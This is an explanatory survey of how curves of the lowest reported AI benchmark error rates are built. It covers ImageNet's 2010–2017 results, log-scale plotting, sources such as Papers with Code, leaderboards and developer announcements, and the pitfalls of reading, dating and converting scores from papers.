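# Tracking the lowest reported error rates on AI benchmarks over time: sources, conversion to error, corrections and faulty answer keys

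## What an error-rate curve shows and how one is built

An error-rate curve shows how the best reported result by an artificial intelligence (AI) system on one fixed test has changed over time. Its height at any date is the lowest share of wrong answers that anyone had reported by then.

People use these curves, and similar ones, to judge how fast AI is improving. Annual surveys such as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) print them for general readers. Forecasters extend a line of best results into the future, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) plots error against the computation used for each system. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the training computation needed to reach a fixed error level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

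### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a rule for scoring the answers. The items make up the test set, and they may be photographs to name, questions to answer or programs to write. The answer key, or ground truth, holds the labels, reference answers or automatic checks that the benchmark treats as correct. A metric is the kind of number that the scoring rule produces. The metric that matters here is the error rate:

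error rate = items answered wrongly ÷ all items in the test set

"Wrongly" means in disagreement with the answer key, which can itself contain mistakes.

What counts as a wrong answer takes some deciding. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a yearly competition in which teams submitted programs that name the object in a photograph. Its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, had 1,000 classes of object and more than a million images, so they could afford only one label per image. A photograph with the label "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would lose the point for a true answer. They therefore let each program name five classes per image and counted an error only when none of the five matched the label. This is top-5 error. Top-1 error is stricter, since the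 program's first guess has to match. As a formula:

top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

N is the number of test images, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 otherwise. The minimum over the five guesses is 0 if any of them is right. The organisers also tried a graded measure, on which confusing two breeds of dog counts as a smaller error than mistaking a dog for a container ship. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

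A leaderboard is a ranked table of results on one benchmark. On ImageNet's official 2017 leaderboard, a team called WMW holds the first five places for classification, and only 19 images out of 100,000 separate its best entry from its worst. The page also ranks the entries by error on localisation, a task in which a program must draw a box around the object as well as name it. WMW ranks near the bottom of that list, with 59% error, because it submitted no boxes. Teams that trained on additional images appear in separate tables.

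A record is a result that was better than every earlier one when it appeared, and the state of the art (SOTA) at a given date is the best result reported up to then. The best-so-far line follows the records. If result i has error eᵢ and date tᵢ, the height of the line at time t is

B(t) = the smallest eᵢ among all results with tᵢ ≤ t

The curve is a running minimum, meaning that it shows the lowest error rate reported so far. It drops when a result sets a record and stays flat otherwise. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) draws it as a line and adds a dot for every result, so readers can see how many results came before each record. Where higher scores are better, the equivalent is a running maximum, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls the "frontier envelope".

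### One series: ImageNet, 2010 to 2017

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, began collecting results of this kind because it could find no good single source for them. EFF mainly wanted to know which types of AI it should start to engage with on legal, political and technical safety questions. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) presents the collection as a notebook, a web document that combines text, data and the code that draws the graphs. The notebook's basic unit is the measurement, which is one system's score on one metric at one time.

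The first three columns below come from the ImageNet table of Eckersley and Nasser. The other two follow by arithmetic.

| Date | Winning entry | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Fall as share of previous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2010 | NEC UIUC | 28.191% | – | – |
| Oct 2011 | XRCE | 25.770% | 2.4 | 9% |
| Oct 2012 | AlexNet / SuperVision | 16.422% | 9.3 | 36% |
| Nov 2013 | Clarifai | 11.743% | 4.7 | 28% |
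| Aug 2014 | VGG | 7.405% | 4.3 | 37% |
| Dec 2015 | MSRA | 3.567% | 3.8 | 52% |
| Sep 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.991% | 0.6 | 16% |
| Jul 2017 | WMW | 2.251% | 0.7 | 25% |

The notebook has one more row, for an April 2015 result marked "withdrawn". The yearly figures in the organisers' own overview, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), are close to the series, though the official 2014 winner was a different entry.

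Over seven years the error fell from 28.2% to 2.25%, a factor of 12.5. The best-known drop came in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a large neural network with 60 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The runner-up that year had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the line would not have moved in 2012. A best-so-far line shows only the leading result, and the other entries may be far behind it.

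The early results are harder to compare because the test was still changing. Russakovsky and colleagues record that 321 of the 1,000 classes changed in 2011 and that dog breeds replaced another 90 in 2012. They still treat the years as comparable because the scale of the data stayed the same. That reasoning is adequate for a twelvefold drop in error, but weak for the 2.4-point drop between 2010 and 2011, which may partly reflect easier classes. In the years they describe from 2012 on, the classes and the test set did not change. From 2012, the error rate fell from 16.4% to 2.25%, or about sevenfold in just under five years.

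ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced the last of the competitions. ImageNet no longer marks the frontier because, as Stanford HAI notes, leading systems already meet or exceed the human level on it. That level is a rough figure. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, the best available measure of skilled human performance comes from two people who learned many of the categories, and the better of them had a top-5 error of 5.1%. The winning entries' error fell below that between 2014 and 2015.

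### Why people plot error

Accuracy is 100% minus the error rate, so the two hold the same information, but readers notice different things in each. On a test of 1,000 items, a system that goes from 98% to 99% accuracy halves its mistakes, from 20 to 10. A system that goes from 50% to 51% reduces its mistakes from 500 to 490, a drop of only 2%. Both steps have the same height on an accuracy graph because each is a gain of one point.

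Plotting error instead of accuracy on a linear scale still gives every one-point improvement the same height. On a logarithmic scale, every halving of the error covers the same vertical distance, so the step from 2% error to 1% is about 34 times as tall as the step from 50% to 49%.

Sarah Constantin (2017), in *more on progress in image recognition*, came to this view after first taking the other one. She had written that image recognition was slowing down, since the yearly gains in accuracy were shrinking. She then accepted that accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%, however fast the systems are closing in on perfection. The algebra is short. If the error shrinks by a constant proportion each year, then

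E(t) = E₀ · e^(−kt), and so −log E(t) = kt − log E₀

The second expression is a straight line with slope k. Accuracy over the same period is 1 − E₀ · e^(−kt), which levels off even though the error rate keeps falling at the same proportional rate. When Constantin replotted the ImageNet results as −log(error), they looked linear to her. Of six other image benchmarks, all but perhaps one showed a rising trend.

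The numbers in the table bear her out. Up to November 2013 the winning accuracy rose by about 5.1 points a year, and after that by about 2.6, which looks like a field running out of steam. The error, however, fell by about 24% a year in the first period and about 36% a year in the second. The organisers reported progress in proportions too: Park and colleagues give reductions of 16.7% and 23.3% for the last two years. (They seem to have worked from rounded error rates; the unrounded ones give 16.1% and 24.7%.)

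A logarithmic scale assumes that zero error is within reach. Ott and colleagues point out that mislabelled test items can keep even the best possible system from a perfect score. A curve that approaches the error floor created by such items will bend for reasons unrelated to the systems, so it helps to check a conclusion on more than one scale. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* used the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse to test whether the 2012 result was a break with the past. AlexNet did not meet the test's threshold of arriving more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend on any of the three. However, the earlier trend covered only two years of competition, so this is weak evidence about what was normal before AlexNet.

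### From paper to curve

Building a curve takes seven steps, and each can introduce a mistake of its own.

1. Choose the benchmark, the version of its test set and the metric. Mixing them puts unlike tests on one line. A top-1 error of 20% and a top-5 error of 5% may well belong to the same system.

2. Collect the results, from leaderboards, earlier collections and papers. A missed record leaves the line too high, and the next record then looks like a bigger leap than it was. The notebook of Eckersley and Nasser includes a log of its own gaps: more than thirty results on Pascal VOC, an older object-detection benchmark, which the import program found and skipped.

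3. Read the right score out of each paper. A paper usually has many. For most of the experiments in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the VGG team used the 50,000 validation images, whose labels researchers can see, and it sent only some systems to the official server for scoring on the hidden test labels. AlexNet's team likewise had two test results in 2012: 16.4% with the training images that the organisers provided and 15.3% with extra ones. Someone who picks the lower figure has switched to a different contest.

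4. Date each result. Eckersley and Nasser date AlexNet's ImageNet result to 13 October 2012, but in their table for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, a result from the same paper has the date 3 December. Their entries from 2002 to 2009 for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, all fall on 1 July, evidently a stand-in for the year. Loose dates can swap two results and so change which of them was a record.

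5. Convert every score to an error rate in the same unit. The same notebook gives ImageNet error as a fraction (0.02251), MNIST error in per cent (0.21) and CIFAR-10 in per cent correct (96.53). A reader who takes the MNIST figure for a fraction turns an error of 0.21% into 21%. A running minimum over the raw CIFAR-10 column picks out the worst systems.

6. Sort by date, keep each result that beats all the earlier ones, and draw the line in steps. A sloping line between two records shows error falling at times when nobody had reported anything better.

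7. Go back to the finished curve. Teams withdraw results, and auditors find faults in answer keys. A curve that nobody maintains keeps the old values: Eckersley and Nasser's notebook has had no update since 2017 and now carries a warning to that effect.

Recording an error rate too low usually distorts the curve more than recording it too high. A rate that is too high usually fails to set a record, and at worst it makes the line drop a little late. A rate that is too low can set a false record that hides later progress. Suppose a typist enters VGG's 2014 result as 0.7405% instead of 7.405%. The line falls to 0.74% in August 2014 and stays there. The winning results of 2015, 2016 and 2017 no longer count as records, so ImageNet progress seems to stop three years early. When time for checking is limited, it makes sense to start with the lowest points.

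## Where the results come from

Nobody keeps a complete record of AI benchmark results, so anyone plotting the lowest error rates over time has to gather results from several kinds of source, each with its own gaps.

| Kind of source | Who enters a result | Who checks it | What tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| List kept by one person | The owner and volunteers | The owner | Results that nobody sends in |
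| Merged collection | Its makers, by hand and by program | Its makers | Entries that the program cannot read |
| Community site | Users, with some automation | Other users, if they look | Papers that no user has got round to |
| Official board | The team behind the system | The organisers, to varying degrees | Teams that do not or may not submit |
| Developer's announcement | The developer | Often nobody outside the company | Settings that gave worse scores |
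| Independent evaluator | The evaluator | Readers, where the evaluator publishes its logs | Systems that the evaluator does not run |

### Lists kept by hand

Research papers usually include a table comparing the new system with older ones, but the table may omit the record. Rodrigo Benenson started *Who is the best at X ?*, a web page of image recognition results, because he thought too many papers left out the best-performing methods. Dozens of volunteers sent in results. Benenson checked each entry once and warned that mistakes might remain.

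The page gives a unit for every benchmark and lists Pascal VOC systems that used only the official training data separately from those that could use any data. For MSRC-21, a benchmark in which programs label the regions of a photograph, Benenson used the original answer key even though a cleaned-up one existed, because most published results used the original. These choices separate results that aren't directly comparable, which a larger collection can easily mix together.

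A list that relies on submissions has more results for the benchmarks that interest its contributors. Benenson's list had 50 results for MNIST and 49 for CIFAR-10, but only 5 for Leeds Sport Poses, a test of finding people's limbs in pictures.

The EFF notebook was partly a merger of lists like this one. Eckersley and Nasser imported Benenson's results with a scraper, a program that copies data from a web page. They wrote another scraper for a table of Atari game scores from a single paper, typed in much of the rest by hand and invited readers to report new results. The import from Benenson's page skipped some Pascal VOC results, including all those listed for the 2007 and 2010 versions. The skipped results were all in mean average precision, a metric for object detection, which the scraper apparently could not handle. Merging lists this way can therefore omit a whole benchmark at once, whereas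 a list kept by hand would miss occasional papers.

Both kinds of list also go out of date without any visible sign. In the notebook's CIFAR-10 table, the best result is 96.53% accuracy, from February 2015, and none of the later rows, which run to July 2017, beats it. A graph of the best result is flat for more than two years, and it would look the same whether researchers had stopped making progress or the collectors had stopped finding new records.

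### Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their software and to tables of results. For years it was the largest collection of benchmark results. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a talk about it that Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, gave at a Stanford workshop in October 2019. At the time, the site had more than 120,000 papers, 23,000 of them with code, and over 2,500 leaderboards. Software gathered the papers and matched them to code, but people still did most of the work on the leaderboards, with some automation. Stojnic asked whether a program could one day read the papers and track the records without human help.

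Since users supplied the results, a record entered the site only if somebody bothered to add it. Ott and colleagues, whose maps of benchmark progress rest on Papers with Code, tested how often that happened. They picked 20 datasets at random from the site, ten in language and ten in computer vision. On Google Scholar they found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited those datasets. They drew 365 of the citing papers at random and read them, looking for results that had been the best at the time. They found 14. The estimate follows in three steps:

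- share of papers with a record: 14 ÷ 365 = 3.84%
- expected number among all the papers: 3.84% × 7,595 ≈ 291
- share that Papers with Code held: 95 ÷ 291 ≈ 33%

The 95 is the number of papers with record results that the site did hold for these datasets.

The estimate of one third is rough because it is based on only 14 papers. Ott and colleagues chose the sample size to give a margin of error of 5%, which is reasonable for a share near one half but large for one of about 4%. The 95% Wilson interval for 14 out of 365 is 2.3% to 6.3%, which corresponds to 175 to 481 record papers in the whole collection. The site's coverage could therefore have been from about 20% to 54%.

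The 14 papers may also exclude records that Papers with Code already held. According to the description of the method, the readers checked whether a paper's result was a record at the time *and* was missing from the site. If the 14 had to meet both conditions, the 291 are only the missing records. The total is then 291 + 95 = 386, and coverage drops to 95 ÷ 386, or about 25%, with an interval of roughly 16% to 35%. However, the later steps of the calculation treat the 291 as all the record papers, whether the site held them or not. The annotations in the supplementary data could be used to check which interpretation is right. If the 14 include papers that the site already held, there should be four or five of those among them, since 95 in 7,595 is the same rate as 4.6 in 365.

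Both figures probably overstate how well Papers with Code represents AI research as a whole, because the test drew its datasets from the site itself. Benchmarks the site had never listed could not lower the score. But Ott and colleagues cite another analysis, which found that the works the site omitted had mostly received few citations.

If the site has only a third of all records, its best-so-far line will be two records behind on average, assuming each record has the same chance of being on the site, independently of the others. For a chance p, the average is (1 − p)/p, so with one-quarter coverage the line would be three records behind. Real coverage is unlikely to be this random, because users notice famous results first. The lag should therefore be smaller for popular benchmarks, and it could be much larger for neglected ones.

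Ott and colleagues considered the coverage sufficient for trends averaged over thousands of benchmarks, which seems fair. Someone drawing a curve for one benchmark should start with the site's table and then search for missing records, beginning with papers that cite the benchmark. They should also check whether higher or lower values are better, since the site sometimes recorded this differently for the same metric on different benchmarks.

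### The closure and what replaced it

Ott and colleagues recommended in 2022 that benchmark creators set up their leaderboards directly on Papers with Code. Meta, which had acquired the site, shut it down in July 2025. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), the old address now leads to Trending Papers, a page run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CodeSOTA has an interest in the matter because it offers replacement leaderboards. Coursera describes Trending Papers as a feed of popular papers with links to their code, so it does not replace the old leaderboards.

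The data survived. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has five datasets:

| Dataset | Rows |
|---|---|
| Evaluation tables | 2,250 |
| Links between papers and code | 300,000 |
| Papers with abstracts | 576,000 |
| Methods | 8,730 |
| Datasets | 15,000 |

The evaluation tables contain the results used to plot a curve. Each of their 2,250 rows is a task, such as image classification, with its benchmarks and their results nested inside, so a user has to unpack the file before sorting results by date. This nesting is why the tables have fewer rows than the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues counted in vision and language alone.

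The archive stops in mid-2025, so a series that runs up to the present must continue from another source. If that source includes a larger share of records than Papers with Code did, the switch alone will make progress seem to speed up in the summer of 2025. Comparing the two sources over a year or two before the closure takes little work and shows how large the effect is.

In 2026 Niels Rogge, of Hugging Face's open-source team, relaunched Papers with Code at a new address. AI agents now read the papers and generate the leaderboards, an idea Stojnic had raised in 2019. At the launch Rogge was still verifying the results personally and had added only prominent papers already known to hold records, for instance in object detection and speech recognition. The new site also accepts papers from outside the usual preprint server, and for tests of coding agents it reports the software that ran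 the model. Starting from known records is an efficient way to collect the lowest error rates, but it misses records that the person choosing the papers has never heard of, which the old site missed too.

Hugging Face's second project, Community Evals, launched in February 2026 and lets a benchmark's own page on Hugging Face host a leaderboard. The people who run the benchmark put its rules into a settings file. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the file's format comes from Inspect AI, a widely used program for running evaluations. The leaderboard collects scores from small files on each model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), anyone can propose a score for any model through a pull request, a suggested change that others can inspect before it goes in. Badges mark a score as verified or as supplied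 by the community, as Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes. The site keeps old versions of every file, which makes it easier than it was on Papers with Code to see who changed a number and when.

Hugging Face's leaderboards have two weaknesses as a source for plotting the lowest error over time. First, a score must be attached to a model page, and companies that keep their models closed do not put them on Hugging Face. The leaderboards therefore mainly cover models that anyone can download, which often do not have the lowest error. Second, the entries have no date. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* lists the fields that a program receives for each entry: rank, model, score, verification status, submitter, source, file, pull request and any notes. The guide suggests looking up the model's release date separately. That date is a usable substitute when the developer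 tested the model at launch, but it is too early when someone else tested the model a year later.

Moving results between all these places still takes a lot of copying. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group drawn from several institutions, launched a common format and a shared store for results, to which developers and outside evaluators can both submit. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), the paper describing the project, followed in June. It describes two problems. Results are scattered over papers, blog posts, leaderboards and log files in incompatible formats, and different testing programs produce different scores. A common format addresses the first problem, but it can only make the second visible by recording which program produced each score.

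### Official boards

Benchmark organisers often keep their own leaderboards and can check results very strictly. ImageNet's organisers scored answers on their own server against hidden labels, so nobody could enter a false number by mistake. However, the leaderboard covered only teams that took part.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming ability, relies more on trust. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives the description of a bug or a missing feature and must change the project's code, and automatic tests then check whether the change works. The tests are public and teams can run them on their own computers, whereas SWE-bench Multimodal, a sister benchmark, accepts only scores computed with the organisers' online tool. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a submission must include the system's answers, the logs and a record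 of its steps, so outsiders can re-examine a suspicious result.

The leaderboard does not reliably show how a system works. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) examined every entry on two of the benchmark's boards and had to search papers, blog posts and LinkedIn for more information. It found that most entries came from industry, especially from small companies and large listed ones.

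Since 18 November 2025, according to SourcePulse, the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has accepted submissions only from academic teams and research institutions, and only for open-source methods with a peer-reviewed publication. The change was meant to favour reproducible research, but it excluded much of the group that had supplied most of the entries. The top score after that date is therefore the best among eligible submissions, and a flat stretch in the curve may just reflect the rule.

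### Developers and outside evaluators

Many of the lowest error rates now appear first in a company's announcement of a new model, and the company itself chooses the benchmarks and runs the tests. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 is a fairly open example. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives the general settings and states that each score is an average over five trials, with some exceptions. The model's system card, a long technical document, gives more detail, including results for some tests under two settings. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 80.6% with extended reasoning before answering and 80.9% without it. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, doubling the reasoning allowance raised the score from 57.8% to 59.3%. The summary table gives the higher figure in both cases. Anthropic says so in footnotes, but a collector who copies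 only the table will not know that each of these scores is the better of two.

A developer's announcement can also contain the lowest reported error for a competitor's model. While running Terminal-Bench, Anthropic noticed that the test machines were running short of memory, which made as many as 13% of results unreliable. A crash caused by the shortage counts against the model even though the model didn't cause it. After Anthropic gave the failing tasks more resources, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.7%, up from the 54.2% that Google had reported, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 48.6%, up from 47.6%. Anthropic reported the higher scores in its footnotes.

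The same system card shows that scores can differ depending on who runs the test. Vals AI, a company that builds and runs benchmarks, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on its FinanceAgent benchmark, which imitates the work of a junior financial analyst, and got 55.2%, an error rate of 44.8%. Anthropic used the same reasoning allowance and the same limit on text length and got 61.07%, an error rate of 38.9%. When it raised the text limit about fivefold, its score was almost unchanged at 61.03%. Anthropic does not explain why its results differ from Vals AI's. Chance is not a convincing explanation, since Vals AI averaged over eight trials, so some undocumented part of the set-up must have differed. This is one model on one benchmark, so it does not show that developers always score six points higher.

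Outside evaluators avoid part of this problem by putting every model through the same procedure. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, maintains a hub of benchmark results and runs many of the tests itself. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, its page for the hardest part of the FrontierMath set of research-level mathematics problems, prints the full instructions that each model receives, links to the code and logs changes to the benchmark. Readers can also read records of models' attempts at the few public problems. The other problems are private, which makes them less likely to end up in a model's training data.

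The instructions also show how an evaluator's choices affect the error rate. Each model may use up to one million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem. Once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message, and it scores zero if it reaches the limit without answering. The published error rate therefore applies to models working under these limits. A developer using more computing power might report a lower rate for the same model, and both figures would be correct.

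Independence is also a matter of degree. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Epoch AI states this on the page and has published a conflict-of-interest statement. The arrangement is worth noting beside OpenAI's results, though it does not show that any score is wrong.

An evaluator may also alter the test for practical reasons. Epoch AI's version of *SWE-bench Verified* covers only 484 of the 500 problems, the ones that Epoch AI has validated on its own computers. Leaving out 16 problems has little effect on a score, but the change can still be larger than many steps on the curve. A system that solves 80.9% of all 500 problems solves 404.5 of them on average. Its score on the remaining 484 would be 80.3% if it had solved all 16 missing problems and 83.6% if it had failed them all, a shift of up to 2.7 points.

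### One benchmark, several curves

Sources differed on the top score for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. On 23 February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave the state of the art as 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. On 27 February, the top score on the official board was 79.2%, shared by two of its 173 entries, according to *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026).

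OpenAI does not name the model behind its 80.9% figure, but Anthropic had published the same score for Claude Opus 4.5. The top two entries on the official board, from live-SWE and Sonar, also ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so the gap does not come from one source including a better model.

| Result for Claude Opus 4.5 | Who built the surrounding software | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic | 80.9% | 19.1% |
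| Official board, joint first | live-SWE; Sonar | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| Official board, joint fifth | mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% | 23.2% |

The main difference is the software around the model. A language model cannot open files or run tests by itself, so a program called an agent or scaffold passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. The same model scores higher with a good scaffold. According to SWE-bench, its full leaderboard compares whole systems, from simple loops to ones that make several attempts and review them. Its separate "bash only" leaderboard is for comparing the models themselves.

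The scores also come from different procedures. Anthropic's 80.9% is an average of five runs. A single run on 500 problems can score 80.8% or 81.0%, but not 80.9%. The board's new admission rule took effect in the month Anthropic released the model, which probably explains why its result was not on the board.

Developers do not always report the lower error. Anthropic's comparison table gives Gemini 3 Pro 76.2%, while the official board lists 77.4% for the model combined with live-SWE's software. A collector who used only announcements or only the board would have missed one of these results.

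The 1.7-point gap between the two top scores is only 8 or 9 problems out of 500. However, Xu and colleagues count 13 increases in the board's top score during 2025, with a median of 0.8 points, so the choice of source changes the top score by about as much as two typical records.

The choice of source also changes the apparent speed of progress. OpenAI's earlier figure of 74.9% is an error of 25.1%. From that starting point, error fell by 24% in six months if the series ends with Anthropic's result, by 17% if it ends with the top of the official board, and by 8% if it ends with the mini-SWE-agent entry. All three results are for the same model. Part of the difference comes from switching sources partway through the series, which is easy to do without noticing.

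A curve of the lowest error rate anyone has reported should use 19.1%, dated to November 2025, with a note that the developer ran the test. A curve meant to compare models under equal conditions should take its points from the bash-only board or from a single outside evaluator, and its error rates will be higher. In both cases, it helps to record with each score who ran the test, what software they used, and which version of the source the number came from. Xu and colleagues cited the exact revision of the leaderboard's files, so others can recover the same 173 entries after the board has changed.

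## Reading a result out of a paper

A research paper on AI usually contains dozens of scores, and only one or two of them belong on a curve of the lowest error rates. In *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) copied by hand every result in the text and tables of 43 machine-learning papers, collecting 3,568 in total, with a median of 61 per paper. An earlier collection from the same papers had kept only the 295 best results. More than half of the 3,568 scores belong to baselines, the existing methods against which a paper compares its own.

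Whoever picks one of these numbers should write down enough detail for someone else to find it and judge whether it belongs in the same series as the previous record.

### What to write down

The entry below is for BiT-L, an image model from Google, on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes instead of ten. The details come from *Large Scale Learning of General Visual Representations for Transfer* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019).

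| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | BiT-L |
| Benchmark and version | CIFAR-100 |
| Split | Official test images |
| Metric | Top-1 accuracy, higher is better |
| Value and spread | 93.60% ± 0.18 (median and standard deviation of five runs) |
| Protocol | First training on about 300 million of Google's own images, then on CIFAR-100 with preset settings |
| Date | December 2019, first preprint |
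| Source | Main results table, first version of the paper |
| Origin | The authors' own measurement |

The split needs its own field because one table can mix results from several splits. Kolesnikov and colleagues used the official test images where these were public and the validation images otherwise. ImageNet's test labels are hidden, so the paper's ImageNet score of 87.76% must come from the validation images, while its CIFAR scores come from test sets. The EFF's ImageNet series contains results on the hidden test set, so BiT-L's score would not fit there even if it were top-5 instead of top-1.

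The recorded value should keep all its decimals. The paper's abstract gives BiT-L's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 99.3%, and the table gives 99.35%. The corresponding error rates are 0.7% and 0.65%, and the first is 8% larger. It also helps to note what a "±" covers. Here it covers the variation between five repeats of the final stage of training, but not the random choice of the 10,000 test images. For an error of 6.4%, that choice adds a standard error of about 0.24 points, more than the 0.18 in the table.

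Origin means whether the authors measured the number themselves or copied it from someone else. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison of ten language-modelling papers submitted to the same conference in 2018. The papers' scores for their best baseline differed by more than 50 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. A score for a rival method may therefore come from a poor rerun, and a copied score may repeat an older mistake, so the safest source for a record is the paper that first reported it.

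The protocol is the field that papers most often leave incomplete. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, gathered 18,127 published scores for four leading language models. Half of the records lack the number of worked examples that the model saw before each question, and 30% lack the prompting method. The team checked a sample and concluded that the papers themselves had omitted these details. They suspect that the missing settings are mostly defaults, but a collector should record them as "not stated" rather than assume this.

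These gaps matter because two scores on the same benchmark and metric can come from different conditions. Speakers at a 2019 Stanford workshop, summarised by Mishra and colleagues, said that published results are hard to compare partly because they differ in data sources, pre-training and the processing of inputs and outputs. ImageNet lists entries that used outside training data in separate tables, but what counts as "outside" depends on the task. On its 2014 results page, the outside data for GoogLeNet's object-detection entry are images from ImageNet's own classification contest.

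Restoring a missing source takes a lot of work. *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* linked its scores to the papers that reported them. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reused those scores but also needed the paper that introduced each benchmark. When that was not the paper that reported the score, a language model had to infer the citation, and software then fetched the paper and checked that the benchmark's name matched.

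### Choosing a date

One result can have several dates. The authors may post a preprint, revise it twice and publish it at a conference the next year. A competition may announce the score before the preprint appears, and a commercial model also has a release date.

On a curve of what anyone had reported, the natural date for a score is the first day the public could read that particular score, usually the date of the first preprint or of the competition's announcement. A revision matters when it changes the number. The first version of the BiT paper gives 87.8% on ImageNet in its abstract, but the later version, retitled *Big Transfer*, gives 87.5%. Dating the 87.5% to December 2019 plots a score that nobody had reported by then, while using the 87.8% plots one that the later version replaced. Recording the version shows readers which score was used.

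A model's release date shows when its abilities became available, which is often what a forecaster wants to know, but it can be far from the date of the report. The search by Park, Kang and colleagues ran to December 2024 and found 12,475 scores for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Dating by release can also place a score before its benchmark was public. Their collection includes a score for GPT-4o on MMIU, a test of understanding several images together, from an August 2024 paper. GPT-4o came out in May, so a curve by release date would show progress on MMIU three months before the benchmark appeared.

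If every date is late by the same amount, the curve moves sideways and its slope stays the same. Mixing rules changes the slope. Eckersley and Nasser, as noted earlier, have two dates for AlexNet's paper, 13 October 2012 in the ImageNet table and 3 December 2012 in the CIFAR-10 table. The next ImageNet record is from 14 November 2013. The annual fall in error between the two is

1 − (11.743 ÷ 16.422)^(365 ÷ days between them)

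The error rate falls by 26.5% a year using the October date (397 days) and by 29.8% a year using the December date (346 days).

A change of date can also remove a record. The same notebook lists a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 95.59% dated 15 February 2015 and one of 96.53% dated 28 February, so the first was the best result for 13 days. If another dating rule put the second paper earlier than the first, the first would never have been a record.

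### A thousand papers by hand

Thompson and colleagues collected results by hand to compare error rates with computing power. They searched arXiv, the main preprint server for AI, for the names of tasks and benchmarks, and used 1,058 papers. From each paper they tried to extract the benchmark and its version, the model's name, its performance, the computation it needed, the hardware and the size of the network. They then cross-checked the results against Papers with Code.

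They dated results by each paper's arXiv identifier, which begins with the year and month. Their example is GPipe, a Google system for training very large networks, whose identifier gives November 2018 and ends in "v5", for the fifth version. The year and month don't change when a paper is revised, so a score that first appeared in version five would also be dated November 2018. The method is quick and consistent, but it can date a revised score too early.

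Even though people read every paper, much of the information was missing. The team had 127 ImageNet papers covering 166 models, and could establish the computation per pass through the network for 62 of the models. For CIFAR-10, they could establish it for 3 of 91 models, too few to analyse.

Their summary of the best result on each benchmark contains an ambiguous entry that a fuller record would have prevented. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share the entry "99.3/93.60" in a table that lists top-1 and top-5 accuracy as the measures for both. The two numbers cannot be top-1 and top-5 accuracy in that order, because top-5 accuracy includes every correct first guess and so cannot be lower than top-1. The BiT paper gives them as top-1 accuracies, 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and 93.60% on CIFAR-100. A collector who took 99.3% as the CIFAR-100 accuracy would record an error of 0.7% instead of 6.4%.

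The two translation tasks, English to French and English to German, also share an entry. It is 35.0 on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human reference translations. According to *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), the paper behind the result, 35 is the score for German and the score for French is 45.6. The slip seems to be confined to the summary. In their projections, Thompson and colleagues start English to French from an "error rate" of 54.4%, which is 100 minus 45.6. (Whether a BLEU score can become an error rate this way is a matter for the next section.)

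The paired rows also have the same number of papers, 72 for the CIFAR benchmarks and 184 for translation. This is probably not an error, because counting each shared figure once brings the total for all benchmarks to 1,049, close to the stated 1,058, while counting them twice brings it to 1,305. The team apparently ran one search for both benchmarks in each pair, and the best scores then ended up in a shared cell too. This makes the table a poor place to copy records from, though it doesn't undermine the paper's analysis. The fields the team collected don't include the test split or the table a number came from, and either would have made the mix-up easier to notice.

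### How software extracts results

AxCell, a system that Kardas and colleagues described in 2020, suggested results for people to review at Papers with Code. It extracts results from a paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up text used to typeset the paper. The source keeps a table's rows and columns intact, whereas software that reads a PDF has to guess where each cell ends. More than 90% of the papers the team considered had source files.

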